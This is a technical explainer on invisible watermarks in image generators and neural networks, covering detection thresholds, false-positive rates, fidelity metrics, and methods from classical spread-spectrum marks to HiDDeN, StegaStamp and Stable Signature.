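# Invisible watermarks in image-generating models: proving ownership and marking artificial origin

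## What a hidden mark in an image generator is for, and how it is measured

An invisible watermark is a hidden signal that a matching detector can read in a picture. Image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, can add one to everything they produce, either while the picture takes shape or as a last step before the user receives it. The signal usually carries a message, often 48 bits long. Some companies add watermarks voluntarily, and the European Union and China now require machine-readable marks on much AI-generated content.

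The demands on a watermark conflict. A stronger signal survives more editing and can hold more bits, but it is also easier to see. A detector sensitive enough to find a damaged watermark will sometimes report one in an unmarked image.

### Three questions about a picture

People use watermarks to answer three questions. The first is whether a picture is artificial. For this, every picture from a generator can carry the same message, because a social network or a newspaper needs only a yes or a no. The second is which user made the picture. The provider gives each account its own message, so a fraudulent picture can be traced to the account that requested it. The third is whose model made the picture. A developer who suspects that another firm is running a copy of her model can look for her message in the pictures that firm sells.

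Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the uses along much the same lines in their survey of the field, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*. A mistake about artificial origin can label a real photograph as generated, while a mistake about which user generated an image can accuse an innocent person. On ownership, Lee and Cho (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* that a match is a statistical decision under a chosen threshold and does not prove ownership on its own. A missing watermark proves very little about an image's origin, since many generators never add one.

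The two main alternatives to a watermark are attached metadata and detectors that look for traces of AI. Attached metadata, such as the signed record of origin defined by the industry standard C2PA, is hard to forge, but re-encoding an image, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to a platform can remove the metadata, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. Detectors need no help from the generator's maker, but in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) consider them less reliable and say they typically leave the exact origin unknown.

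### From noise to picture

Most recent in-generation watermarks, which are embedded while the model makes the picture, are for latent diffusion models. The usual test case is Stable Diffusion, whose makers published its weights in 2022. Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, while its latent has only 16,384. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses pixels into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels.

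Training begins with the latent of a real picture, x_0, and buries it in random noise:

x_t = sqrt(ābar_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε

Here ε is an array of draws from the standard normal distribution, and ābar_t is the share of signal left at step t, which falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When ābar_t is 0.64, x_t is 0.8 times the latent plus 0.6 times the noise. These coefficients are square roots because ābar_t is a share of variance. A second network, the U-Net, takes x_t, the step number and an encoding of the picture's caption, and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

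Generation runs in the opposite direction. The program draws an array of pure noise, the starting noise, and the U-Net predicts which part of it to remove. Writing ε̂ for the prediction and solving the equation above for x_0 gives an estimate of the finished latent:

x̂_0 = (x_t − sqrt(1 − ābar_t) ε̂) / sqrt(ābar_t)

Early estimates are vague, so the program does not jump straight to x̂_0. It steps to a slightly less noisy mixture and asks the U-Net again. In DDIM, a widely used procedure for this, the next mixture is

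x_(t−1) = sqrt(ābar_(t−1)) x̂_0 + sqrt(1 − ābar_(t−1)) ε̂

In practice the program skips most of the training steps and takes a few dozen larger ones. Then the VAE decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. DDIM in this form adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise and description always give the same picture. Someone who has the model can therefore also run the calculation roughly backwards, from a picture to an estimate of its starting noise.

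### Where the mark can sit, and who can reach it

A watermark can enter at any stage of this process.

| Place | What the maker changes | How a detector finds the mark | What a user who holds the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The random array, which receives a pattern or an encoded message | It runs the model backwards and inspects the estimated noise | Draw ordinary noise instead |
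| U-Net | The weights, so that denoising leaves a signal in the latent | A trained network reads the finished picture | Retrain or replace the U-Net |
| VAE decoder | The weights, so that decoding leaves a signal in the pixels | A trained network reads the finished picture | Retrain or replace the decoder |
| Finished pixels | Nothing in the model; a separate program alters the picture | A trained network reads the finished picture | Skip the separate program |

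A watermark can be added in one part of an image generator and detected in another. Lee and Cho classify Stable Signature, which retrains the VAE decoder, under pixels because that is where the detector finds the message. Developers who want to release a model, however, need to know whether the mark is in its weights. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) therefore separates schemes that put the mark into the weights from schemes that alter the procedure around them. Only the first kind lets a developer release a model without giving users an obvious way to turn the watermark off.

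A company that serves a model keeps it on its own computers and gives users black-box access, meaning they send descriptions and receive pictures. The company controls every stage, so it can put the mark in any of the four places. A company that publishes its model's weights gives everyone white-box access, so users can skip any step outside the weights. The standard example is the early public code of Stable Diffusion, which came with a watermark added after generation. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Stable Signature* that a user could turn it off by disabling one line of code.

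For a served model, the choice of watermark depends largely on upkeep. Gowal and colleagues chose to add the watermark after the image is generated because Google runs many generators and keeps replacing them, and one detector can then cover them all. They also expect detection to run several orders of magnitude more often than marking, because platforms scan what people upload. This is a disadvantage for watermarks in the starting noise, since each check requires running a diffusion model backwards. They accept that adding the watermark afterwards slightly delays every picture and always alters it somewhat.

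Access to the detector is separate from access to the generator. An outsider may have no access to the detector, may be able to submit pictures and see the verdicts, or may have the detector's weights. Fernandez and colleagues showed that an attacker with the weights can adjust a picture until the message disappears, and warned that such an attacker could also write someone else's message into an unmarked picture. Developers therefore tend to keep the weights secret, which is a problem if the public is meant to check pictures itself.

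### Reading the message

Bit accuracy is the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly. Guessing gives about 50%, so a score of 60% means that almost none of the message is left.

Average bit accuracy can be misleading. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PixelSeal, which adds a watermark with a 256-bit message after the image is generated, at a gentle setting. After ordinary JPEG compression, the detector still read 98.8% of the bits correctly but recovered the complete message from only 31.8% of the pictures. Every picture still passed a test for whether enough bits matched a message the checker already knew. The watermark is therefore excellent for confirming a suspected origin but, without error correction, poor for identifying an unknown one.

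Most uses require deciding whether a picture is marked, and two rates measure how well a detector does this. The true positive rate is the share of marked pictures that the detector declares marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures that it declares marked. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. A common practice, which *AquaLoRA* (2024) follows, is to fix the false positive rate at one in a million and then count how many of 1,000 marked pictures the detector finds. Such a low rate matters in practice because, as Fernandez notes, a rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms a day on a platform that receives billions of pictures daily.

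Gowal and colleagues point out that a working detector has a single threshold, because it has no information about whether an image has been cropped or compressed. Many papers neglect this point. Studies that set a new threshold for each kind of edit report better results than any real detector would achieve.

Tracing accuracy is the share of marked pictures that the detector assigns to the right user out of a stated number. It is usually a harder test than detection. In Lee and Cho's comparison, Tree-Ring, a mark in the starting noise, reached a true positive rate of about 70% at a false positive rate of 1%, but the detector picked the right pattern out of 2,048 only 12.5% of the time. Two tracing figures are comparable only if the tests used the same number of users and the same rules. Some tests assume that the picture carries a mark and choose the nearest candidate. Others let the detector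 report no match, which is the correct result for most pictures on the internet.

### The threshold for a 48-bit message

How many of 48 bits have to match before a detector may declare a picture marked? The usual calculation assumes that an unmarked picture yields independent fair bits, as if the detector tossed 48 coins. It compares those bits with a message that the checker already knows, which in this setting goes by the name of key. The probability of at least k matches is

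FPR(k) = [C(48, k) + C(48, k+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2^48

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. There are 73,629,072 strings that agree with the key in exactly 41 places, and 87,825,941 that agree in 41 or more. Dividing by 2^48, about 281 trillion, gives 3.1 × 10^-7, or roughly 3 in 10 million. A threshold of 40 would give 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million, and it is the one Fernandez and colleagues use for a single key.

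Tracing changes the sum, because an unmarked picture now gets one chance to match for every user. With N independent keys the probability that it matches at least one is

FPR(k, N) = 1 − (1 − FPR(k))^N

For a million users and a threshold of 41, this comes to about 27% of unmarked pictures that would point to some innocent user. *GaussMarker* (2025) uses a shortcut, multiplying the rate for one key by N, which gives 31% here and is accurate only when the result is small. To bring the overall rate below one in a million, the rate for each key has to fall below one in a trillion. That requires a threshold of 47 matches out of 48, since 46 still gives an overall rate of about 4 in a million.

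| Matches required | One key | 1,000 keys | 1,000,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3.1 × 10^-7 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 0.27 |
| 44 | 7.6 × 10^-10 | 7.6 × 10^-7 | 7.6 × 10^-4 |
| 47 | 1.7 × 10^-13 | 1.7 × 10^-10 | 1.7 × 10^-7 |

A higher threshold misses more marked pictures. Suppose editing leaves a watermark with a bit accuracy of 95% and the errors are independent. A threshold of 41 matching bits then catches 99.8% of the marked pictures, and a threshold of 47 catches 30%. The same watermark can therefore look nearly perfect at detection and fail at tracing, which needs the higher threshold.

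Longer messages ease the problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that with a 256-bit message, requiring 167 matching bits (65%) keeps the false-positive rate for one key below one in a million, whereas a 48-bit message requires 85% to match. But a longer message is harder to hide and to keep intact. In the same tests, a 1,024-bit watermark lost too many bits to compression to meet the benchmark's standard. Gowal and colleagues take another approach, using one test for whether a watermark is present and another for what it contains.

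### When unmarked pictures do not behave like coin tosses

All of these figures assume independent, fair bits, an assumption that may not hold for real unmarked pictures. Fernandez and colleagues found that, before correction, their own detector produced bits from unmarked pictures that were "correlated and highly biased". If each bit of an unmarked picture matched the key with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, a threshold of 41 would wrongly flag about 1 picture in 8,000 as marked, some 400 times the rate calculated for fair bits. To correct the detector's output, Fernandez and colleagues added a linear step, known as whitening, that removes the bias and the correlation.

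*VideoMarkBench* (2025) argues that if the provider draws the key at random, each bit of the key has an even chance of matching what the detector reads, no matter how biased the detector is. This is correct, but only as an average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. A provider who uses a single key on a billion pictures may have drawn an unlucky one, and a biased detector will then repeatedly raise false alarms on the same sort of picture.

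Measurements of false positives have given mixed results. *LaWa* (2024) checked 48-bit messages against unmarked pictures and found fewer false positives than the theory predicts at every threshold above 33. This is reassuring, but the result is an average over 100 messages and could hide one with a high false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues distrust rates derived from assumptions and instead count false positives on large collections of real pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that even a detector that makes no mistakes must be tested on 3,688 independent unmarked pictures before one can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below one in a thousand. By the same calculation, showing a rate below one in a million requires about 3.7 million pictures.

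Sometimes the decision rule causes false alarms. TrustMark, another watermark added after the image is generated, has a detector that repairs damaged messages with an error-correcting code and reports a watermark whenever the repair succeeds. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested its four variants on untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped versions of 85 unmarked pictures. Depending on the variant, the detector raised a false alarm on at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures. Random bits quite often lie close enough to some valid message for the repair to work. As in the million-user problem, each valid message adds another chance of an accidental match. When the researchers instead required at least 74 of the 100 transmitted bits to match one expected message, the false alarms stopped. With only 85 pictures, however, that result shows only that the true rate is probably below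 about 4%. The much smaller figure of one in a million still depends on the coin-toss assumption.

### What the mark does to the picture

Fidelity, meaning how little the watermark changes the pictures or their quality, is harder to measure than detection. The usual measures compare either a marked picture with its unmarked version or two collections of pictures.

The simplest measure of how much a mark changes a picture is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10 log10(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the marked and unmarked pictures. A PSNR of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and 30 decibels to about 8. PSNR doesn't account for where the error falls, though the same error may be invisible in grass and obvious in a clear sky. Pictures from Stable Signature have a PSNR of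 only about 30 decibels relative to their unmarked versions, yet Fernandez and colleagues report that even a trained eye can hardly tell them apart, because the decoder has learned to place its changes in textured areas. PSNR can also be very low when the mark does no harm, since a mark in the starting noise may lead to a different but equally good picture.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and correlation within small windows and averages the results; identical pictures score 1. It tracks visible structure better than PSNR does, but the average can still hide a small area of visible damage, and the common version uses only brightness, so it misses colour shifts. LPIPS feeds both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to human judgements. Its training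 data is mostly ordinary photographs, so it is less reliable on logos or line drawings. DreamSim is a newer learned distance, fitted to human judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. It responds mainly to content, pose and layout, so it suits watermarks that change the composition but may barely register a faint pattern across the whole picture.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares collections and needs no matching pairs. A recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

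FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1 Σ_2)^(1/2))

A lower FID is better. Because FID compares collections of images, it can miss a flaw that badly spoils a few pictures, and small differences mean little. In tests of Stable Signature, the watermark changed FID by between −0.3 and +0.6 depending on the task, but the negative values aren't evidence that a watermark improves pictures. A less obvious harm is a loss of variety, which can happen when a key fixes part of the starting noise for every picture. Gowal and colleagues describe this as extremely difficult to test for.

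Which watermark appears to damage an image less can depend on the measure, so a paper that reports only one measure can favour either scheme. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared Watermark Anything and a variant of TrustMark, two schemes that add the mark after the image is generated, at their default strengths. Watermark Anything did less damage by PSNR (45.3 decibels against 42.1) but more than three times as much by LPIPS (0.0099 against 0.0027).

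For this reason, Gowal and colleagues use PSNR and SSIM only to compare versions during development and leave the final judgement to people. Team members see a marked and an unmarked picture side by side and try to pick out the marked one. The aim is a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters see one picture at a time, as an ordinary user would, and look for flaws. If they find flaws about equally often in marked and unmarked pictures, the team counts the watermark as invisible. The team also includes pictures that are hard to mark and rare in standard test collections, such as black-and-white photographs, pixel art, slow colour gradients and logos with large areas of a single colour.

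## From marks in pictures to marks in neural networks, 1990s to 2021

Digital watermarking began in the early 1990s, when the spread of the internet made it easy to copy pictures, music and films. Some early schemes changed pixels directly, for example by flipping the lowest-order bit of selected pixels. Changing a brightness from 150 to 151 is invisible, but JPEG compression or slight blurring scrambles the same bits. Film studios needed sturdier watermarks. According to Fernandez, they put a different one in each distributed copy of a film so that they could trace a leaked recording to whoever received that copy.

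### Spreading a weak signal over many frequencies

Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996), in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, argued that a robust watermark has to be placed in the parts of a picture that matter most to how it looks. Compression discards details that viewers will not miss, along with any mark hidden in them, and an attacker can erase those details without spoiling the picture. Because changes are easiest to see in the important parts, the mark has to be very weak in each of them to stay invisible.

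To find those parts, a program converts the picture from pixels into frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine texture, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) splits a picture into a half-size version and three sets of finer detail. The program changes the coefficients slightly and converts them back into pixels. In its simplest form the change is

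c'_i = c_i + α x_i

where c_i is a coefficient, α is the strength of the mark and x_i is +1 or −1, chosen at random from a secret seed. The detector multiplies each coefficient by the matching x_i and adds up the n results:

Σ x_i c'_i = Σ x_i c_i + αn

In the first sum on the right, the picture's coefficients now have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of the order of σ√n, where σ is their typical size. The mark's contribution grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 coefficients of typical size 10 and a strength of 0.5, the picture contributes roughly ±1,000 and the mark 5,000. The detector finds the mark easily, although each coefficient changed by only a twentieth of the typical size.

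A longer message reduces this advantage. Suppose the program divides the same coefficients among 48 bits and writes a 0 by reversing the signs of that bit's x_i. Each bit then gets 208 coefficients. The mark contributes about 104 to each sum and the picture contributes about ±144, so the detector reads only about 76% of the bits correctly. Restoring the original margin requires either 48 times as many coefficients, which the important parts of the picture may not contain, or a mark almost seven times as strong, which people may notice.

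Cox and colleagues' scheme in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (1997) avoids part of the problem by comparing the marked picture with the original. Subtracting the original removes the first sum, leaving only the damage from editing as noise. A photographer can do this with her own files, but a social network checking an unknown upload has no original to subtract.

Frequency-domain watermarks that can be read without the original image were still in use when image generators arrived. Fernandez and colleagues note that the watermark in Stable Diffusion's early public code combines the two transforms. A test script from Stability AI, which the software company Qodo reproduces, reads a 136-bit message, enough for 17 characters.

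The detector's sum works only if every x_i is paired with the right coefficient, so cropping or rotating a picture can destroy the match while leaving the signal intact. This misalignment explains the weakness better than the reason Cao and colleagues give, which is that classical marks play no part in making the picture. Later schemes also work on finished pictures, yet they survive cropping and changes of perspective. Designers found remedies, such as frequency coordinates in which a rotation becomes a simple shift, but each kind of damage needed a different remedy.

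### Training an encoder and a decoder together

With neural networks, designers can instead train a watermarking system to withstand damage to the image. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) started from a known weakness of networks that recognise objects, which is that changes too faint for people to see can completely alter their output. The researchers reasoned that if a network responds to such changes, it should also be able to read a message in them.

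HiDDeN consists of three networks and a distortion step. The encoder takes a picture and a message and produces a marked picture. It receives a copy of the whole message at every pixel position, so it can write any bit anywhere. The distortion step then crops, blurs or compresses the result, and the decoder tries to read the message from what is left. The decoder averages its responses over the whole picture, much as a classical detector adds up many weak contributions. The third network, the adversary, tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

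L = L_M + λ_I L_I + λ_G L_G

L_M is the mean squared difference between the original and decoded messages, and L_I is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the unmarked and marked pictures. L_G is log(1 − A), where A is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the marked picture is unmarked, so it falls as the encoder gets better at fooling the adversary. The factors λ_I and λ_G set how heavily visible changes count in the loss. If both were zero, the encoder could make the message plainly visible, while very high values would train it to change nothing. For watermarking, Zhu and colleagues used λ_I = 0.7 and λ_G = 0.001. Even the small weight on the adversary mattered, since a model they trained without it left visible flaws.

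JPEG compression was difficult to include in training because it rounds its coefficients. Training depends on measuring how a small change in the encoder's output affects the decoder's errors, but rounding usually removes such a change. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained with an imitation of JPEG that deletes high-frequency DCT coefficients. Fernandez describes a simpler method that researchers now often prefer, in which the program applies real compression when it computes the decoder's errors but ignores the compression when it works out how to correct the encoder.

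Zhu and colleagues tested 30-bit messages on 1,000 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. After real JPEG compression, a model trained without distortions read 50% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. Training on imitated JPEG compression raised this to 85%. If the errors are independent, the decoder would still recover the complete message from fewer than one picture in a hundred.

Training with distortions also lowered picture quality. In the brightness channel, the PSNR fell from 44.6 decibels for the model trained without distortions to 30.1 for the one trained on simulated JPEG compression. A model trained on all the distortions in turn reached 33.6. Zhu and colleagues explain this in terms of the classical trade-off, in which a message needs redundancy to survive damage, and redundancy reduces either capacity or invisibility.

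Zhu and colleagues compared HiDDeN with Digimarc, a commercial watermark, on ten pictures. HiDDeN did better when cropping left a tenth of the picture, where Digimarc failed on all ten, but Digimarc did better under blurring and compression. Ten pictures is a small sample, and because Digimarc's output shows only success or failure, the researchers had to estimate which bit accuracy would count as a success.

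They also trained a version of HiDDeN for secret communication and tested whether a program that detects hidden messages could identify its pictures. The program was right 98% of the time when it could use the trained encoder. It did no better than chance when it could use only copies of HiDDeN trained from different random starting weights. Each training run evidently produces its own hidden pattern, so the trained weights serve as a secret key.

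### Surviving a printer and a camera

In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) took on the harder task of hiding a web link in a photograph so that a phone could read it from a print. Their encoder takes a 400 by 400 pixel picture and a 100-bit string and outputs a residual, a faint pattern that the program adds to the picture. Later schemes often multiply the residual by a strength factor, which lets the user trade visibility against robustness without retraining.

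Between encoder and decoder, Tancik and colleagues simulated what a printer and a camera do to a picture. The program moves each corner by up to 40 pixels to imitate a slanted view, blurs the picture, shifts its colours, adds noise and applies an approximation of JPEG. The loss has four parts:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

L_R measures the size of the residual, L_P is the LPIPS distance between the two pictures, L_C comes from a critic with the same role as HiDDeN's adversary, and L_M penalises errors in the message. Training worked better in stages. The decoder first learned to read undamaged pictures with no penalty for visibility. The penalties and distortions then increased gradually, with the distortion that simulates a slanted view increasing most slowly. The encoder also tended to put distracting patterns along the edges of the picture, perhaps to help the decoder locate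 it, so Tancik and colleagues raised the penalty there.

They then printed or displayed 105 marked pictures on each of six printers and screens, and photographed every copy with each of three cameras. Average bit accuracy over the 1,890 photographs was 98.7%. To find out which distortions mattered, they trained further versions and compared them using a consumer printer and a phone camera.

| Distortions during training | Bit accuracy after printing and photographing |
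|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Colour shifts, noise and JPEG | 51% |
| Slanted view and blur | 89% |
| All of these | 99% |

HiDDeN, which was trained on cropping but not on slanted views, reached 65% with its shorter message. Learned watermarks are therefore robust mainly to the kinds of damage their designers simulated in training.

Bit accuracy averaged 98.7%, but some photographs could not be decoded. StegaStamp uses 56 of its bits for the link and 40 for error correction, which can repair fewer than five wrong bits. With an office printer and a webcam, a quarter of the photographs had a bit accuracy of 94% or less, too low for the repair to work. The tests were also fairly easy, since Tancik and colleagues worked in a darkroom with fixed lighting and cropped the photographs by hand. Outside the laboratory, the weakest part was the separate network that finds the picture in the camera's view.

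Tancik and colleagues tuned each StegaStamp model to reach a bit accuracy of at least 95%, so longer messages visibly degraded the image. PSNR fell from 29.9 decibels at 50 bits to 28.5 at 100 and 21.8 at 200. Even at 100 bits, people could sometimes see the residual in large smooth areas such as sky. StegaStamp still became a common baseline for watermarks in image generators.

Once trained, the decoder from these systems can score how well any picture carries a given message and show which small changes would improve the score. A developer can therefore discard the encoder, keep the decoder fixed and adjust an image generator until its pictures contain the message. Fernandez and colleagues built Stable Signature around such a decoder.

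### A message in the weights

A company that shares or sells a trained network may want to recognise the network itself, whatever it produces. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the first watermark for this purpose and tested it on networks that classify images.

They chose one layer, which consists of many small filters, and averaged the weights over the filters to get a list w of M numbers. Averaging matters because someone could shuffle the filters, adjust the next layer to match and have a network that behaves exactly as before. The owner also keeps a secret matrix X with one row per message bit, filled with random draws from the standard normal distribution. To read bit j, she multiplies the weights by row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

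b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

To write the message, she adds a penalty to the network's usual training loss E_0:

E(w) = E_0(w) + λ E_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

y_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i X_ji w_i))

Here b_j is the bit she wants, and y_j is a softened reading of it between 0 and 1. If she wants a 1, a reading of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a reading of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The matrix stays fixed while training changes the weights, so the network learns its task and the message at the same time.

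As in Cox's scheme, a secret random pattern spreads each bit over all the available numbers. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits can share the same weights because the rows of a random matrix are nearly perpendicular. But when Uchida and colleagues tried to write more bits than there were numbers in w, either the penalty stayed high or the network became less accurate.

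Within that limit, the mark had almost no effect on accuracy. A network with 256 bits in 576 numbers misclassified 7.97% of its test pictures, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. Large networks can work about equally well with many different settings of their weights, and the penalty steers training towards one that also encodes the message. But when Uchida and colleagues wrote the message directly into a finished network, without further training on its task, the gentlest setting that gave a correct message raised the error to 10.57%.

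All 256 bits survived further training on new data. They also survived when Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, a common way to compress a network. When they set 80% to zero, only two bits were wrong. Writing a second 256-bit watermark into the same layer corrupted 31% of the first when w had 576 numbers, but only 0.4% when it had 2,304.

The check multiplies the suspect network's weights by the secret matrix X, so the owner needs both. If someone runs a stolen copy behind a website that returns only the network's answers, the owner cannot get the weights and cannot run the check.

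### Secret inputs with chosen answers

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) marked a network with a backdoor, a hidden reaction to particular inputs that security researchers normally treat as a threat. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures, gives each a random label such as "automobile", and includes a couple of them in every batch of training data. The network memorises these labels while learning its ordinary task. To check a suspect network, the owner submits the 100 pictures and counts how many of the chosen labels it returns. This requires only black-box access, meaning she can query the network without seeing inside it.

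On a task with ten categories, the marked network gave the chosen label for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked network did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, at 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without it. The evidence can be very strong even if a copy no longer gives the chosen label for many of the 100 pictures. If an unmarked network matches each label with probability one in ten, the chance of 50 or more matches is about 6 in 10^24. This calculation assumes that the owner chose the labels before seeing the suspect network's output. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographically sealed record of the labels in advance, which guards against false claims of ownership.

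Adi and colleagues tested how well marks survive retraining by resetting the last layer of marked networks and retraining all the weights. Networks that had learned the secret pictures from the start of training kept the chosen answers better than networks that had learned them afterwards, which lost many of those answers on a task with 100 categories.

In the basic method, each check also reveals the secret pictures. Anyone who sees them can train the network to answer them differently, so the method suits a court or another trusted examiner better than a public test. An owner could prepare several sets and reveal one at a time, but a network can memorise only so many before its accuracy suffers. Adi and colleagues also sketch a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing the set. Abstract pictures are also unusual inputs for a picture-sorting service, so an operator who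 expects such checks could refuse to answer.

### Marking the training data

Neither of these methods leaves a trace in a network's ordinary output. A classifier returns a single label, which has no room for a message, but an image generator returns a whole picture, which does. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) used this room in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures and learns by trying to fool a second network, which tries to tell those pictures from real ones.

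Yu and colleagues left the GAN and its training procedure unchanged. They trained an encoder and a decoder, used the encoder to put the same message into every training picture, and then trained the generator on those pictures. The decoder could read the message in the generator's pictures, although nobody had added it to them directly. By giving each generator its own message, they could also tell which one had made a picture.

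They called this transfer surprising, and it worked only with learned watermarks, not classical ones. It probably worked because a message present in every real picture becomes part of what a real picture looks like, so generated pictures that lack it are easier to tell from real ones. Classical marks may be too faint or too irregular for the networks to pick up.

The method needs only one picture from a suspect generator, and because the mark is in the weights, a user who receives the model cannot simply skip it. However, it scales badly because the message has to be in place before training begins. A developer who wants to change the message, or to give a thousand customers a thousand different messages, has to train the whole generator again each time, and one who already has a trained model has to start over. Marking the training pictures would be easier, even for a generator like Stable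 Diffusion, whose developers trained it on pictures from LAION, a collection of billions. At a hundredth of a second each, two billion pictures would take about 230 days of computing, which 300 processors could finish in under a day.

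## Marks in the image decoder and in the starting noise, from 2023

Marking the training data puts a message into a generator's weights, but every new message means training the generator again. In 2023, two teams marked existing latent diffusion models with much less computation. Fernandez and colleagues retrained only the VAE decoder. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, changed the noise that image generation starts from and left every network as it was.

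### Stable Signature: one message per decoder

Stable Signature works in two stages. In the first, Fernandez and colleagues trained an encoder and a message extractor together, much as in HiDDeN. The encoder takes a picture x_o and a 48-bit message m and produces a faint pattern δ, and the program adds a scaled copy of it:

x_w = x_o + α δ

The program then crops, compresses or otherwise edits x_w, and the extractor tries to read the message. Training reduces a single loss, the same penalty for wrong bits that Uchida and colleagues used:

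L_m = −Σ_i [m_i log σ(m'_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m'_i))]

Here m'_i is the extractor's raw output for bit i, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike HiDDeN, this stage has no penalty for visible changes and no adversary, because the researchers use the encoder only to train the extractor and then discard it. A cap on the encoder's output keeps the pattern from growing without limit. Leaving out the penalty and the adversary raised bit accuracy and allowed a longer message.

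In the second stage, the extractor stays fixed and the developer picks one message. The VAE encoder compresses an ordinary picture into a latent z. The original decoder D turns z back into a picture x'_o, and a copy of the decoder, D_m, turns the same z into a picture x'. Training adjusts the copy to reduce

L = L_m + λ_i L_i

L_m now measures how far the message extracted from x' is from the chosen message. L_i measures the visible difference between x' and x'_o, using a metric related to LPIPS that penalizes changes less in bright or busy areas, so the decoder learns to hide the message in texture. By default, λ_i is 2. Fine-tuning takes 100 steps with four pictures each, about a minute on a single GPU.

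This training does not involve the diffusion process, so the same marked decoder works for generating pictures from text, editing them, filling in missing areas and enlarging them.

The second stage also includes no simulated edits, so all the robustness comes from the extractor. Fernandez and colleagues checked this with smaller extractors for 16-bit messages. When they trained the extractor without simulated edits, it read 50% of the bits correctly from the marked generator's pictures after JPEG compression and 56% after a quarter turn. With simulated edits in the first stage, these figures rose to 90% and 99%. Cropping made little difference either way.

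The main tests used the researchers' own text-to-image model, with 2.2 billion parameters, and ten different messages. At a threshold that should give one false alarm in a billion pictures, the detector found 99% of the unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area. It found 65% after a combined edit that cropped half the picture away, brightened the rest and compressed it. The false-alarm rate comes from the coin-toss formula because it is too small to measure directly.

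To test tracing, they made 1,000 decoders, each with a different message, and generated 100 pictures with each. They then added the messages of imaginary users who had generated nothing, to simulate a larger service. With 100,000 users, the detector traced 98% of unedited pictures to the right user, but only 40% after the combined edit. It missed the rest, but never traced a picture to the wrong user. A user who publishes three pictures edited this way has a nearly 80% chance of being traced through at least one.

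Stable Signature was no more robust than a watermark added afterwards. On pictures with the combined edit, HiDDeN read 98% of the bits correctly and Stable Signature 92%. The advantage of Stable Signature is that the mark is built into the weights and adds no time per picture. It does poorly on very uniform pictures and when the model repaints only a small area of an unmarked original. In the second case, bit accuracy was 89% even before any editing.

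Two users can also combine their copies to avoid being traced. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged the weights of two marked decoders, the extractor read bits correctly where the two messages agreed and at random where they differed. Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places, so the pictures would match each user's message in about 36, fewer than the 44 needed to trace one user among 1,000. The researchers suggest codes that can identify users who collude, but they did not build them in.

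*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, from 2026, revisits the second stage. Because Stable Signature discards the encoder, the image decoder can learn any pattern that the extractor can read. In the paper's method, DistSeal, the decoder also learns from the original marking network. The paper reports that DistSeal preserved the original pattern much better when both methods transferred the same watermark into the same decoder. With either method, putting too much weight on the message made it easier to read in unedited pictures but made the mark less robust to every edit in the test. A developer who tunes a watermark only on unedited pictures could easily miss this loss of robustness.

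### Many messages in one decoder

Fine-tuning a decoder for each customer takes a minute, which is practical for a firm with a thousand customers. For a million accounts, it would take almost two years on one GPU, and the service would have to store a million decoders and load the right one for each request. *METR* (2024) calls this need for a separate decoder per message the main limit of the approach.

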